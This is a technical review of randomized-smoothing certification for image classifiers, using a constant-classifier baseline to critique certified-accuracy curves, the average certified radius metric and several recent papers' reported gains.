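The constant classifier's certified radius depends on σ because of how smoothing's guarantee is proved. Brau and colleagues describe smoothing as a kind of Lipschitz bound, in which Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance for any base classifier. For a constant classifier it doesn't change at all, but this can't be determined from the votes, which are all the procedure uses. The procedure therefore applies the general limit of 1/σ, and a larger σ lowers that limit, which increases the certified radius.

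There are consequently two correct ways to draw the constant classifier's curve:

- If all the curves on the plot use one σ, draw the line at the class share up to σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), with the same N and α as the other curves, and at zero beyond that.
- If each point on a curve comes from the best σ for that radius, draw the line across the whole plot, since the constant classifier can also choose a larger σ for a larger radius.

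Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best σ at each radius. The constant classifier's full horizontal line is misleading next to a curve for a single σ, because the evaluation cannot certify the trained classifier beyond a certain radius, and past that radius it appears to do worse than the constant classifier.

### Where trained classifiers meet the line on CIFAR-10

A curve's *crossing radius* is the largest radius at which its certified accuracy is at least as high as the constant line. Certified accuracy never rises with the radius, so a curve that falls below this horizontal line stays below it. The curve's *excess* at a given radius is its certified accuracy minus the constant line, in percentage points. In the earlier example with ten images, the ordinary classifier had a crossing radius of 0.4 and an excess of 10 points at r = 0.25 and −10 points at r = 0.5.

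Sun and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with seven methods, using N = 100,000 and α = 0.001. Gaussian training, the simplest, adds noise to the training images. The next five methods are refinements by other researchers. Sun and colleagues built the last one to show that a method can raise the average certified radius by concentrating on easy images. The table lists the methods in this order, with their certified accuracies at σ = 1 in per cent.

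| Radius | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| MACER | 39.5 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 43.7 | 36.9 | 30.5 | 24.0 | 21.4 | 18.4 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Consistency | 45.7 | 37.8 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 19.6 | 16.6 | 13.9 | 11.6 |
| SmoothMix | 42.4 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 23.9 | 20.8 | 18.6 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
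| CAT-RS | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 14.2 |
| Easy-image training | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 23.1 | 20.6 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Constant classifier | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Gaussian training falls below the constant classifier between radii 1.50 and 1.75, at about 1.70 by linear interpolation. At 1.75 it is 0.8 points lower, a real difference given a standard error of about 0.3 points on 10,000 test images. At 2.50 the constant classifier certifies more than four times as many images. Choosing a different σ would not help, because the smaller values that Sun and colleagues tested score even lower at 1.75.

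At 2.50, the largest radius in the table, the other six methods are still above the line, by only 1.6 points (Consistency) to 6.1 points (easy-image training). If the curves kept falling as fast as they do between the last two radii, Consistency would cross the line at about 2.7, CAT-RS at about 2.9 and easy-image training at about 3.2, all below the limit of 3.81. Such curves usually flatten out, so the true crossings are probably somewhat later.

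At σ = 0.25, the seven methods certify between 32.4% and 48.3% of the images at radius 0.75, far above the constant classifier's 10%, but all of them certify 0.0% at radius 1.00. With N = 100,000, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.95, as the table of limits shows. A constant classifier would also drop from 10% to zero beyond that radius, despite being perfectly robust. Using about 218,000 copies would bring it back to 10% at 1.00, and trained classifiers might recover some of their predictions as well.

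A smaller budget lowers the limit, which matters when comparing papers. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.75, Sun and colleagues report certified accuracies from 4.8% to 23.0%. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report 0.00% at the same σ and radius for a classifier that certified 11.22% at 1.50. They used 10,000 copies, which lowers the limit from 1.91 to 1.60. A reader comparing the two papers at 1.75 could mistake the effect of a smaller budget for a weaker defence. The *Canaries* study uses 10,000 copies on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 in some of its tests on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. At its σ of 0.25, the limit is 0.80 with 10,000 copies and 0.62 with 1,000. It measures certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, where the limit has no effect.

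### Two, ten and a thousand classes

On two balanced classes, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy can lose 40 points before its certified accuracy falls to the constant classifier's. On ten classes it can lose 80 points, and on ImageNet's thousand, 89.9. The constant classifier's line can therefore be above much of a defence's curve when there are two classes, but it matters mainly at large radii when there are ten and is barely visible on an ImageNet plot.

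On CIFAR-10, Gaussian training reaches 9.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.75, which is below the constant classifier's 10%. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that Gaussian training reaches 9.0% at σ = 1 and radius 3.50, which is 90 times the constant classifier's 0.1%. CAT-RS and SmoothMix both reach 17.0% there.

The crossing radius is of little use for judging an ImageNet classifier. Certified accuracy is still between 9% and 17% at radius 3.50, and the largest radius that can be certified is 3.81, so the curves almost certainly stay above the constant classifier's 0.1% up to that limit. The crossing radius is then 3.81 for every method, a value set by σ, N and α. Certified accuracy at a chosen radius is more informative, and subtracting the constant classifier's 0.1% from it makes almost no difference.

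Many ImageNet evaluations also use too few images to resolve the constant classifier's line at 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 images, so a constant classifier would score zero on their sample if its class were missing and at least 0.2% otherwise. Their certified accuracy of 12% at radius 3.0 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is fifteen times the height of the line. *LipNeXt* runs some of its experiments on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, which raises the line to a still negligible 0.25%.

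### Converting relative gains into points

A large percentage gain may be over earlier methods that do worse than a constant classifier, as in the LeFCert comparison. Papers on randomized smoothing often report percentage gains at large radii, where the earlier results are low. Subtracting the constant classifier's certified accuracy from both the new and earlier results shows whether either method beats it.

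Three recent papers compare their methods with earlier work at large radii. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different amount of noise for each pixel and reports improvements of up to 182.6%. Dual smoothing (Sun, Mao and Vechev) picks one of several noise levels for each image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation, which cuts the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 seconds to 0.7. The table compares each method with a strong earlier one reported in the same paper.

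| Method and dataset | Radius | New | Earlier | Relative gain | New, above line | Earlier, above line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric noise, MNIST | 2.25 | 97% | 40% | +142.5% | 86 points | 29 points |
| Asymmetric noise, CIFAR-10 | 2.25 | 65% | 23% | +182.6% | 55 | 13 |
| Asymmetric noise, ImageNet | 3.50 | 38% | 19% | +100% | 37.9 | 18.9 |
| Dual smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 25.8% | 21.3% | +21% | 15.8 | 11.3 |
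| Dual smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 2.50 | 2.96% | 2.34% | +26% | −7.0 | −7.7 |
| Laplace-bridged, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 75.2% | 74.0% | +2% | 65.2 | 64.0 |
| Laplace-bridged, ImageNet | 1.00 | 46.5% | 50.1% | −7% | 46.4 | 50.0 |

For MNIST the line is at 11.35%, the share of ones in the test set.

Dual smoothing's 26% gain at radius 2.50 is worthless in practice. It amounts to only 0.6 points, and a constant classifier certifies more than three times as many images as either method. At radius 1.00, the abstract gives a smaller relative gain, 15.7%, but this gain is worth having because it amounts to 4.4 points and both methods are above the constant classifier's curve. By interpolation, dual smoothing falls below that curve at a radius of about 1.64.

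The CIFAR-10 result for asymmetric noise passes this test easily, with a gain of 42 points and both methods above the line. The relative gain is even larger when measured by excess over the line, 55 points against 13. This always happens when both results are above the line, because subtracting the same amount from both increases their ratio. The ratio can become enormous when the lower result is close to the line, so it is safer to report the two excesses in points than to divide one by the other.

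Hong and colleagues also report a gain of 121.1% on ImageNet, but by a different measure. When the noise is unequal across pixels, the certified region is stretched, and the certified radius depends on the pixel with the least noise. The other measure averages over all pixels, which reflects the region's volume. An attacker can choose the weakest direction, so the radius is the right basis for comparison with a constant classifier. The gain in radius is 100%.

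Some of the earlier methods in these comparisons are so weak that outperforming them is uninformative. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2.25, four of the methods that Hong and colleagues list have certified accuracies of 9%, 4%, 1% and 0%. In the text, they also contrast their own 75% at radius 1.25 with 1% for RANCER, an earlier method that a constant classifier would beat by nine points.

Lin and colleagues include baselines trained without noise. Three of these have a certified accuracy between 6.8% and 9.1% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0, which is already below the constant classifier. Another, tested under the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), stays between 9.1% and 10.6% from radius 0.5 to 3.0. A constant classifier would also produce a flat curve at about that height.

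### When a large excess comes from the certificate

A curve that stays far above the constant classifier's line at large radii may come from a better defence or from an invalid certificate. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the software for a Lipschitz method called GloRo. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although most of them had adversarial examples within that distance. The resulting lead of about 87 points over a constant classifier would have been meaningless.

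The highest results in the table raise similar doubts. In the best version of the asymmetric method, a small network uses the clean image to set the noise for each pixel and an offset that the method adds to the image. Hong and colleagues then keep these settings fixed for every perturbed version of the image, and argue that the certificate is therefore sound. But the certificate covers a classifier that has access to the clean image, while a deployed system would receive only the perturbed image and would have to choose its settings from that.

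A constant classifier shows how much vulnerability a certificate can miss under this assumption. Suppose an undefended network labels the clean image, and the offset encodes that label so clearly that the base classifier can recover it at any noise level. The smoothed classifier is then constant for that image. Its vote is unanimous, so increasing σ can make the certified radius arbitrarily large. Certified accuracy equals the undefended network's clean accuracy at every radius, but an attacker can still fool that network by changing the image before it chooses the label.

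Hong and colleagues' theorem does not exclude this case. In their experiments the offset can be as large as 1 in every pixel, enough to replace one picture with another, and they observe that the network produces large offsets to compensate for strong noise. Their results do not show how much of the score comes from this effect. Until someone tests the method with settings chosen from the perturbed image, its 55-point excess is not comparable with that of an ordinary smoothed classifier.

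Dual smoothing also chooses the noise level based on the image, but it closes this gap. Sun, Mao and Vechev prove that the noise level may vary between images as long as it is constant throughout the certified region. A second smoothed classifier picks the level and certifies that small perturbations would not change its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii.

Lin and colleagues' results include a direct check on the Laplace-bridged method. The method runs the network once on the clean image, uses a straight line to approximate how noise changes the scores, and draws its 100,000 votes from a probability distribution fitted to that approximation. The votes therefore reflect the approximation rather than the network. A theorem limits the approximation error when the scores vary little under noise, but the certified radius does not account for this error.

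At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires p_A to be at least 97.7%. Lin and colleagues report that 75.2% of CIFAR-10 images meet this condition and have the right label, using a network trained without noise. They also report that ordinary sampling for such a network, at the same σ and with 100,000 real noisy copies, certifies 8.4% of images at radius 0 and 0.0% at radius 1.0. With that many copies, the lower bound on a p_A of 98% would be within about 0.2 points of the true value, so sampling could not have missed three quarters of the test set. Unless the two results come from very different networks, the approximation is badly wrong, and direct measurement puts the classifier 10 points below the constant line at radius 1.0 instead of 65 above it.

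Results from direct sampling, with noise that does not depend on the clean image, are much lower on CIFAR-10. The best in Sun and colleagues' comparison is 38.9% at radius 1.00, which is 28.9 points above the constant classifier. The margin shrinks to 6.1 points at radius 2.50. On ImageNet, the highest such result at radius 1.0 in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* is 52.4%, or 52.3 points above the constant classifier. It comes from an earlier method that removes the noise with an image-generation model before classifying.

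## Why the average certified radius can rank a constant classifier first

When the curves of two defences cross, each is better at some radii, so many papers rank them by average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set with misclassified inputs counted as zero. A constant classifier's ACR is its certified radius times the share of test inputs that belong to the class it predicts. Increasing σ or the number of noisy copies raises that radius, and therefore the ACR, without lowering the classifier's accuracy.

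### One number for a whole curve

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) introduced the ACR in *MACER*, a paper on training a network to maximize its certified radii directly. They point out that two models are hard to compare unless one has the higher certified accuracy at every radius. Their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.25 are an example. MACER certifies 81% of images at radius 0 and 59% at 0.5, compared with 74% and 57% for the earlier method SmoothAdv, but at 0.75 SmoothAdv leads by 47% to 43%. The ACR ranks MACER first, by 0.556 to 0.538. Zhai and colleagues also used the ACR to choose which SmoothAdv models to compare against. For each σ, they took the one with the largest ACR from the hundreds that SmoothAdv's developers had released.

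The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. In the earlier example with ten images, the ordinary classifier's radii on its nine correct predictions add up to 5.2, so its ACR is 0.52. The constant classifier, which always answers "cat", is right on six images, so its ACR is 0.6 times its certified radius. This is higher than the ordinary classifier's ACR once that radius exceeds about 0.87.

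Sun and colleagues surveyed papers on randomized smoothing at four leading conferences from 2020 to 2024. They found 13 that propose a general-purpose method and use the standard certification procedure. Ten of these customize the model and claim the best result to date. Eight of the ten report the average certified radius (ACR), and seven of those eight do not improve certified accuracy at every radius, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the seven papers' claims rest on the ACR alone. This is slightly harsh, because a paper can also claim the best result at particular radii, and *MACER* reported its accuracy at each radius alongside the ACR. But a claim to be best overall needs some way of weighing the radii against each other, and these papers used the ACR for that.

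### A constant classifier can reach any average

Sun and colleagues prove that for every target M, however large, some certification budget N gives a constant classifier an ACR above M. The proof is short. Suppose there are K classes. The most common one must make up at least 1/K of the test set, and the constant classifier that outputs it is right on all of those inputs. Each gets the radius of a unanimous vote, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), where α is the accepted error probability. Therefore

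ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit. To exceed M, N must satisfy α^(1/N) > Φ(MK/σ). Taking logarithms, which are negative on both sides, and solving for N gives

N > log α / log Φ(MK/σ).

The paper's appendix prints the fraction upside down, as log Φ(MK/σ) / log α, rounded up, plus one. With α = 0.001, that fraction is always between 0 and about 0.1, so the printed N is 2 for every target, which is too few noisy copies to certify anything. The error doesn't affect the theorem, which needs only that some sufficient N exists, but it understates the N required.

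The next table gives the requirement for CIFAR-10, where K = 10. The same ACR can be reached with more copies at σ = 1 or with a larger σ and the usual 100,000 copies.

| Target ACR | Copies per image at σ = 1 | σ with 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.534 (Gaussian training at σ = 1) | 150 million | 1.40 |
| 0.844 (best in Sun and colleagues' comparison) | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.21 |
| 1 | 9 × 10²³ | 2.62 |
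| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁸⁹ | 5.25 |

At a fixed σ, then, the theorem matters little in practice with ten classes. With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier's ACR on CIFAR-10 is about 0.38σ, or 0.10, 0.19 and 0.38 at the three noise levels that Sun and colleagues tested (0.25, 0.5 and 1). The weakest trained classifier at each level scores 0.486, 0.562 and 0.534. Papers usually compare ACRs at the same σ, where the constant classifier ranks last.

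If σ may vary, the constant classifier ranks first by a wide margin. At σ = 3 its ACR is 1.14, higher than that of any trained classifier in the comparison, although it labels 90% of the images wrongly.

On ImageNet, the constant classifier needs a σ of about 281 to pass the best tabulated ACR of 1.071. Its certified radius is then 1,071, although no two images of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels, are more than 388 apart. If an evaluator capped all radii at that distance, the constant classifier could score at most 0.39 on ImageNet, less than any trained classifier in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, capping radii at the maximum distance between images would still allow it to score 5.5.

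### An order that depends on the number of copies

With two classes, the constant classifier can rank first without a special σ. Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. They compare a constant classifier with one that is right about every input and has p_A = 0.9 on each, meaning that it labels 90% of the input's noisy copies correctly. The first three rows of the table come from Sun and colleagues, and the last follows from the same formulas.

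| Copies (N) | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, classifier with p_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking by ACR reverses twice as the number of copies grows. Going from 50 copies to 100 raises the second classifier's ACR by 0.212 and the constant classifier's by 0.185, which puts the second classifier ahead. It gains more because the lower bound on its p_A is far below 0.9 with so few copies. Going from 100 to 200 raises the constant classifier's ACR by 0.163 and the second classifier's by 0.153, and the constant classifier retakes the lead. It stays ahead beyond 200 copies. Its ACR can grow without limit, while the second classifier's cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28.

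The leads at 100 and 200 copies are too small to matter in themselves. The example is troubling because changing N, a choice about computing time, changes which classifier ranks first even though the classifiers themselves stay the same.

In the last row, with 100,000 copies, the second classifier's certified accuracy is 100% up to radius 1.26 and zero beyond, while the constant classifier's is 50% up to radius 3.81. For attacks of size 1, the second classifier is the better choice because it protects twice as many inputs. The constant classifier has the higher ACR only because the average weights radii from 1.26 to 3.81 as heavily, per unit of distance, as radii below 1.26.

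### Why nearly unanimous votes earn the most

The same increase in p_A adds much more radius when p_A is already close to 1. If σ = 1, the radius is Φ⁻¹(p_A), and its slope is 2.5 just above p_A = 0.5, 37 at 0.99 and about 300 at 0.999. At the highest p_A that a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies can establish, the slope is about 3,600, more than a thousand times its value just above one half. Below one half the slope is zero, because the prediction is wrong or cannot be certified.

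Sun and colleagues compare two improvements, each certified with 100,000 noisy copies of the image. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an image that the classifier already gets right increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0, although the classifier has only gone from mislabeling ten noisy copies in a thousand to mislabeling one. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on an image that it always got wrong adds the same amount to the ACR, although the classifier has now learned to recognize the image. If training raises p_A on a hard image only from 0 to 0.49, the ACR does not change.

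Zhai and colleagues had already found that maximizing the radius directly made training unstable, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ is so large near 1. They therefore stopped rewarding increases in an image's radius once it reached a set value. With their settings that value is 4σ, slightly more than the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify, so the limit stabilizes training while still rewarding increases across the whole range that the evaluation can measure.

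To see whether the methods developed since then favour easy images, Sun and colleagues measured the size of the gradient each image produces for a network's parameters during training. They called an image easy if its p_A was above 0.5 and hard if below. Under Gaussian training, the gradient from an easy image is 0.45 times as large as that from a hard one. The ratio is 0.78 for Consistency, 0.99 for SmoothMix, 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS, which has the highest ACR of the five. The ratio only loosely tracks the ACR, since SmoothAdv has a higher ratio than Consistency and SmoothMix but a lower ACR than either. The distributions of p_A are clearer evidence. Compared with Gaussian training, the later methods leave more CIFAR-10 images with p_A near 1 and more with p_A near 0. Sun and colleagues point out that a face-recognition system could have a high ACR and never learn to recognize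 certain people.

### A record ACR from easy images

If favouring easy images raises the ACR, a method designed to do only that should score well. Sun and colleagues built one by making three changes to Gaussian training. Their method appears as "easy-image training" in the CIFAR-10 table in the previous section.

- After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the training set, they estimate p_A for every training image from 100 noisy copies and permanently discard the images below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5.
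- Every ten passes, they estimate the certified radius of each remaining image from 16 noisy copies, and show the network the images with larger radii more often.
- For each random noise pattern, they search for a similar one of the same overall size that makes the network mislabel the image, and train on that. Easy images otherwise provide almost no mistakes to learn from. If the original pattern already causes a mistake, it stays as it is, so the hard images get no extra help.

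CAT-RS had the highest ACR among the earlier methods at all three noise levels.

| σ | Gaussian | CAT-RS | Easy-image training | Easy-image, mean of three runs | Training images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.564 | 0.561 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.760 | 0.759 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.843 | 58% |

The record is clear only at σ = 1. The leads at the smaller noise levels are 0.002 and 0.003, and at σ = 0.25 the mean of three runs is slightly below CAT-RS. These margins are much smaller than the differences between laboratories' results for the same method. For MACER at σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues reported 0.556 and Sun and colleagues reported 0.529. For Gaussian training at σ = 1, they reported 0.458 and 0.534 respectively, perhaps because Sun and colleagues trained with four noisy copies of each image at a time.

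Easy-image training did not set a record on ImageNet, where the reweighting step was left out to save time, but it recovered 95%, 96% and 85% of the ACR gap between Gaussian training and the best method at the three noise levels. This result is less damaging to ACR than a record would have been, but it still shows that a method that deliberately neglects hard images can achieve most of the ACR gain from several years of research.

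Each of the three changes raises the ACR on its own. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, discarding raises it from 0.534 to 0.665, targeted noise to 0.690 and reweighting to 0.695. Discarding alone also lowers clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%. At σ = 0.5, however, it raises clean accuracy from 65.7% to 68.4%, and certified accuracy at every nonzero radius reported, compared with Gaussian training in the same set of experiments. A higher ACR therefore does not always mean that other images did worse, and the ACR alone is not enough to tell whether they did.

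### Testing the proposed replacements on a constant classifier

Sun and colleagues want researchers to stop using the ACR for randomized smoothing, and they propose two replacements. The first, for methods certified with the same N and α, is the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. By this measure, a constant classifier on CIFAR-10 has 10% certified accuracy at every radius, so it comes last at small radii and first at any radius where every trained classifier has fallen below 10%.

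Their second proposal, for evaluations in which the budget varies, is to publish the distribution of p_A, measured with a large N. This distribution gives the share of test images with p_A of at least p, for each threshold p from 0.5 to 1. One model is better than another if its share is higher at every threshold. A reader can convert the distribution into certified accuracy for any budget without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 with only 100 copies and α = 0.01 requires a p_A of at least 0.81. The easy-image model reaches that on 31.6% of images, so its certified accuracy would be about the same.

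This proposal needs a careful definition of p_A. Sun and colleagues formally define it as the probability of the most likely class, whether or not that class is correct. A constant classifier then has p_A = 1 on every image and beats every trained model. Their plots must instead use the probability of the correct class, because they equate the share of images above 0.5 with clean accuracy.

The constant classifier certifies the correct class for 10% of CIFAR-10 images at every threshold. Gaussian training at σ = 1 gives a larger share up to a threshold of about 0.955 and a smaller share beyond it, so by the rule neither model is better. The same is true of any trained classifier if the probabilities are exact, because its p_A is then always below 1 and its share at the last threshold is zero. With 100,000 sampled copies, a trained classifier can have the larger share at every threshold if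 all its votes are correct on more than 10% of the images.

Both replacements show where the constant classifier is better and where it is worse, which the ACR does not, but neither ranks it last. They also leave many pairs of serious methods without a clear order. At σ = 0.5, for instance, easy-image training has the highest ACR but the lowest share of all the methods at thresholds below 0.75.

Changing what the average covers can reduce this problem while still giving a single number. The average can stop at the largest radius that matters in the application, or it can be taken over thresholds on p_A spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 instead of over radii. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the second method to measure how much certified accuracy falls when fewer copies are available. Certified accuracy averaged this way would give a constant classifier exactly its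 class share at any σ. In the two-class example, the classifier with p_A = 0.9 would rank first with 80%, against 50% for the constant classifier.

The table applies both ideas to CIFAR-10. The last two columns for trained classifiers are estimates from the published curves.

| Classifier | ACR | Area up to radius 1 | Average over p_A thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.534 | 0.37 | 30% |
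| CAT-RS, σ = 1 | 0.815 | 0.37 | 34% |
| Easy-image, σ = 1 | 0.844 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Constant, σ = 1 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Constant, σ = 3 | 1.14 | 0.10 | 10% |

Up to radius 1, the three trained classifiers perform almost equally. Easy-image training's entire lead over Gaussian training, 0.31, comes from larger radii. That lead matters only if attacks of that size are a concern, which evaluators have to decide before choosing a score.

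### What can be said for the ACR

The ACR is a reasonable summary under narrower conditions than its users have assumed. It ranks the constant classifier last when there are ten or more balanced classes and all models use the same σ and N. A model with higher certified accuracy than another at every radius also has a higher ACR. For example, at σ = 0.25, easy-image training beats CAT-RS at every threshold on p_A and has a higher ACR in the same evaluation.

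The gains at large radii are also real. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 and radius 2.5, easy-image training does better than the constant classifier, while Gaussian training does much worse. Sun and colleagues say that the field "has indeed made progress over the years". They object to a score that makes progress at large radii look like progress everywhere.

Sun, Mao and Vechev, three of the four authors, later used the record model in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. Their system sends each image to one of two classifiers, one specialized in small radii and one in large. They chose the record model, which favors easy images, for the large radii. A classifier that performs poorly on hard images can still be a good component if another classifier handles those images. Their tables report certified accuracy at each radius but not the ACR.

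### Average radii in papers since 2025

Other researchers still report the average certified radius (ACR). Two months after the conference where Sun and colleagues presented their critique, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reported state-of-the-art certified accuracy and ACR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its method trains the classifier to tolerate the errors of a model that removes noise before classification. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, from the same month, also treats ACR and certified accuracy as important quantities in randomized smoothing.

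*RRISE* (2026) uses an average radius for a narrower purpose, to check that its shortcut does not inflate the radii of borderline inputs. The shortcut replaces the thousands of noisy copies with a single run of a second network that predicts the outcome of the vote. *RRISE* averages the radius only over inputs whose lower bound on p_A is between 0.5 and 0.75, and gets 0.08 on CIFAR-10, the same as with full sampling. A constant classifier has no inputs in that range, so it cannot distort the check.

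*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* also uses the area under the certified-accuracy curve to choose σ, picking the single value that maximizes this area for each method. For a classifier, that is the σ with the highest ACR, and for a constant classifier it would always be the largest σ available. The paper uses the abbreviation ACR for the certified accuracy at a given radius, rather than the average certified radius.

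Other 2026 papers mainly compare methods by certified accuracy at each radius. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this metric because a score should penalize both unstable and wrong predictions. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) lists it for several radii and noise levels and reports that its method, HyCAS, is best in every case.

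Such a list lets readers check individual results that an average would hide. For example, HyCAS's reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 is 8.52% at radius 2.0, which is eight times σ. Standard randomized smoothing would need about 10¹⁶ noisy copies of each image to certify that radius, even for a constant classifier, so either HyCAS's certificate relies on more than sampled votes or the figure is wrong.

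## Imbalanced tasks and tasks where only one class needs protection

A constant classifier can have high certified accuracy when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose a malware detector classifies 1,000 files, of which 20 are malicious. A classifier that always answers "benign" has a certified accuracy of 98% at every radius but detects none of the malicious files. One that always answers "malicious" is correct and certified at every radius on all 20 malicious files, but it also blocks all 980 benign ones. The table compares both with a hypothetical trained detector, at a radius where it correctly labels and certifies 18 of the malicious files and 931 of the benign ones.

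| Certified accuracy | Always "benign" | Always "malicious" | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files | 98% | 2% | 94.9% |
| Malicious files | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Benign files | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Average of the two classes | 50% | 50% | 92.5% |

Over all files, the trained detector is about three points worse than "always benign". To beat that baseline, it would have to fail on fewer than 20 of the 1,000 files, counting both classes. When classes are this uneven, a constant classifier may be the most accurate robust classifier possible.

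Class-averaged certified accuracy is the mean of the certified accuracies of the separate classes. A constant classifier scores one divided by the number of classes whichever label it outputs, so choosing the most common label doesn't raise this baseline. The trained detector is 42.5 points above it. But the average gives one malicious file the weight of 49 benign ones, which may not match how harmful the two kinds of error are. The average is also imprecise when a class is small. With 20 malicious files, the detector's 90% certified accuracy on malicious files has a standard error of about seven points.

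The average also counts certificates on benign files, which are of little use if nobody attacks those files. Malware authors want their own programs to pass as benign and usually gain nothing when a harmless program is blocked.

### Certifying one class and moving the threshold

*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) defines a certification problem with two classes, only one of which, the sensitive class, needs certificates. In spam filtering, the sensitive class is spam. The classifier computes a score g(x) and outputs the sensitive class if g(x) + τ > 0, where the user chooses the threshold τ. Raising τ makes the classifier assign more inputs to the sensitive class, which enlarges the certificates for that class and lowers accuracy on the other. As τ grows without limit, the classifier approaches a constant classifier,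 with infinite certified radii on the sensitive class and zero accuracy on the other.

A single curve of certified accuracy on the sensitive class therefore depends on τ as much as on the quality of the classifier. Pfrommer and colleagues instead plot this accuracy as a surface over the radius and the difference between the two classes' clean accuracies, which changes with τ. They compare the surface to a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots detections against false alarms as the threshold moves. The classifier that always predicts the sensitive class is at the edge where the difference is +100 points, and its certified accuracy on that class is 100% at every radius. The classifier that always predicts the other class is at the opposite edge, −100 points, where the surface is at zero.

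Most certification methods need too much computation to produce the whole surface, so Pfrommer and colleagues compare methods at the threshold where the two clean accuracies are equal. No constant classifier can meet this condition, because its two accuracies are 100% and zero. The nearest equivalent is to choose the label by a fair coin toss before seeing the input. On average this is right half the time on each class, and changing the input doesn't affect it, so the reference line on such a plot should be at 50%.

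The rule stops a method from ranking higher just because it flags more inputs, but it selects a threshold that few operators would use. In the example above, a detector with 98% accuracy on both classes would catch about 20 malicious files and block about 20 good ones. An operator who wants fewer false alarms has to lower τ, which shrinks the certificates, possibly more for one method than for another. The methods might therefore rank differently at the operator's threshold than at equal accuracies.

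### The feature-convex certificate

The method that Pfrommer and colleagues propose makes certificates cheap by requiring the score to be a convex function, one that never falls below any of its tangent planes. The score and its slope at one input then limit how quickly the score can fall in any direction. Before computing the score, the classifier may apply a fixed transformation φ to the input, with Lipschitz constant Lip(φ). With the threshold written in, the certified radius for an input in the sensitive class is

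R = (g(φ(x)) + τ) / (Lip(φ) · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖*).

The last factor measures the slope. For ℓ1 radii, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, it is the largest entry of the gradient. The radius is 8 if the numerator is 4, the largest entry is 0.5 and Lip(φ) is 1. Nothing limits how quickly a convex score can rise, so the formula gives no certificate for the other class.

As with a Lipschitz certificate, a constant classifier with a flat score gets an unlimited radius. Pfrommer and colleagues show that the slope can be zero on the sensitive class only if the classifier is constant. But a constant classifier can still get a finite radius. For example, the convex score x² + 1 is always positive, so with τ = 0 the classifier always predicts the sensitive class, but at x = 1 the score and the slope are both 2, and the formula gives a radius of 1.

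The experiments used four pairs of classes. The MNIST 3-8 and CIFAR-10 cat-dog pairs come from datasets described earlier. The Fashion-MNIST pair is shirts and T-shirts, from a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Malimg contains malware files displayed as greyscale images, with one pixel per byte. The table gives clean accuracies at the balanced threshold.

| Task | Clean accuracy, feature-convex | Clean accuracy, other methods | Seconds per input, feature-convex | Seconds per input, Gaussian smoothing |
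|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3-8 | 99.0% | 98.4–100% | 0.0016 | 2.2 |
| Malimg | 97.9% | 97.7–98.6% | 0.0030 | 112 |
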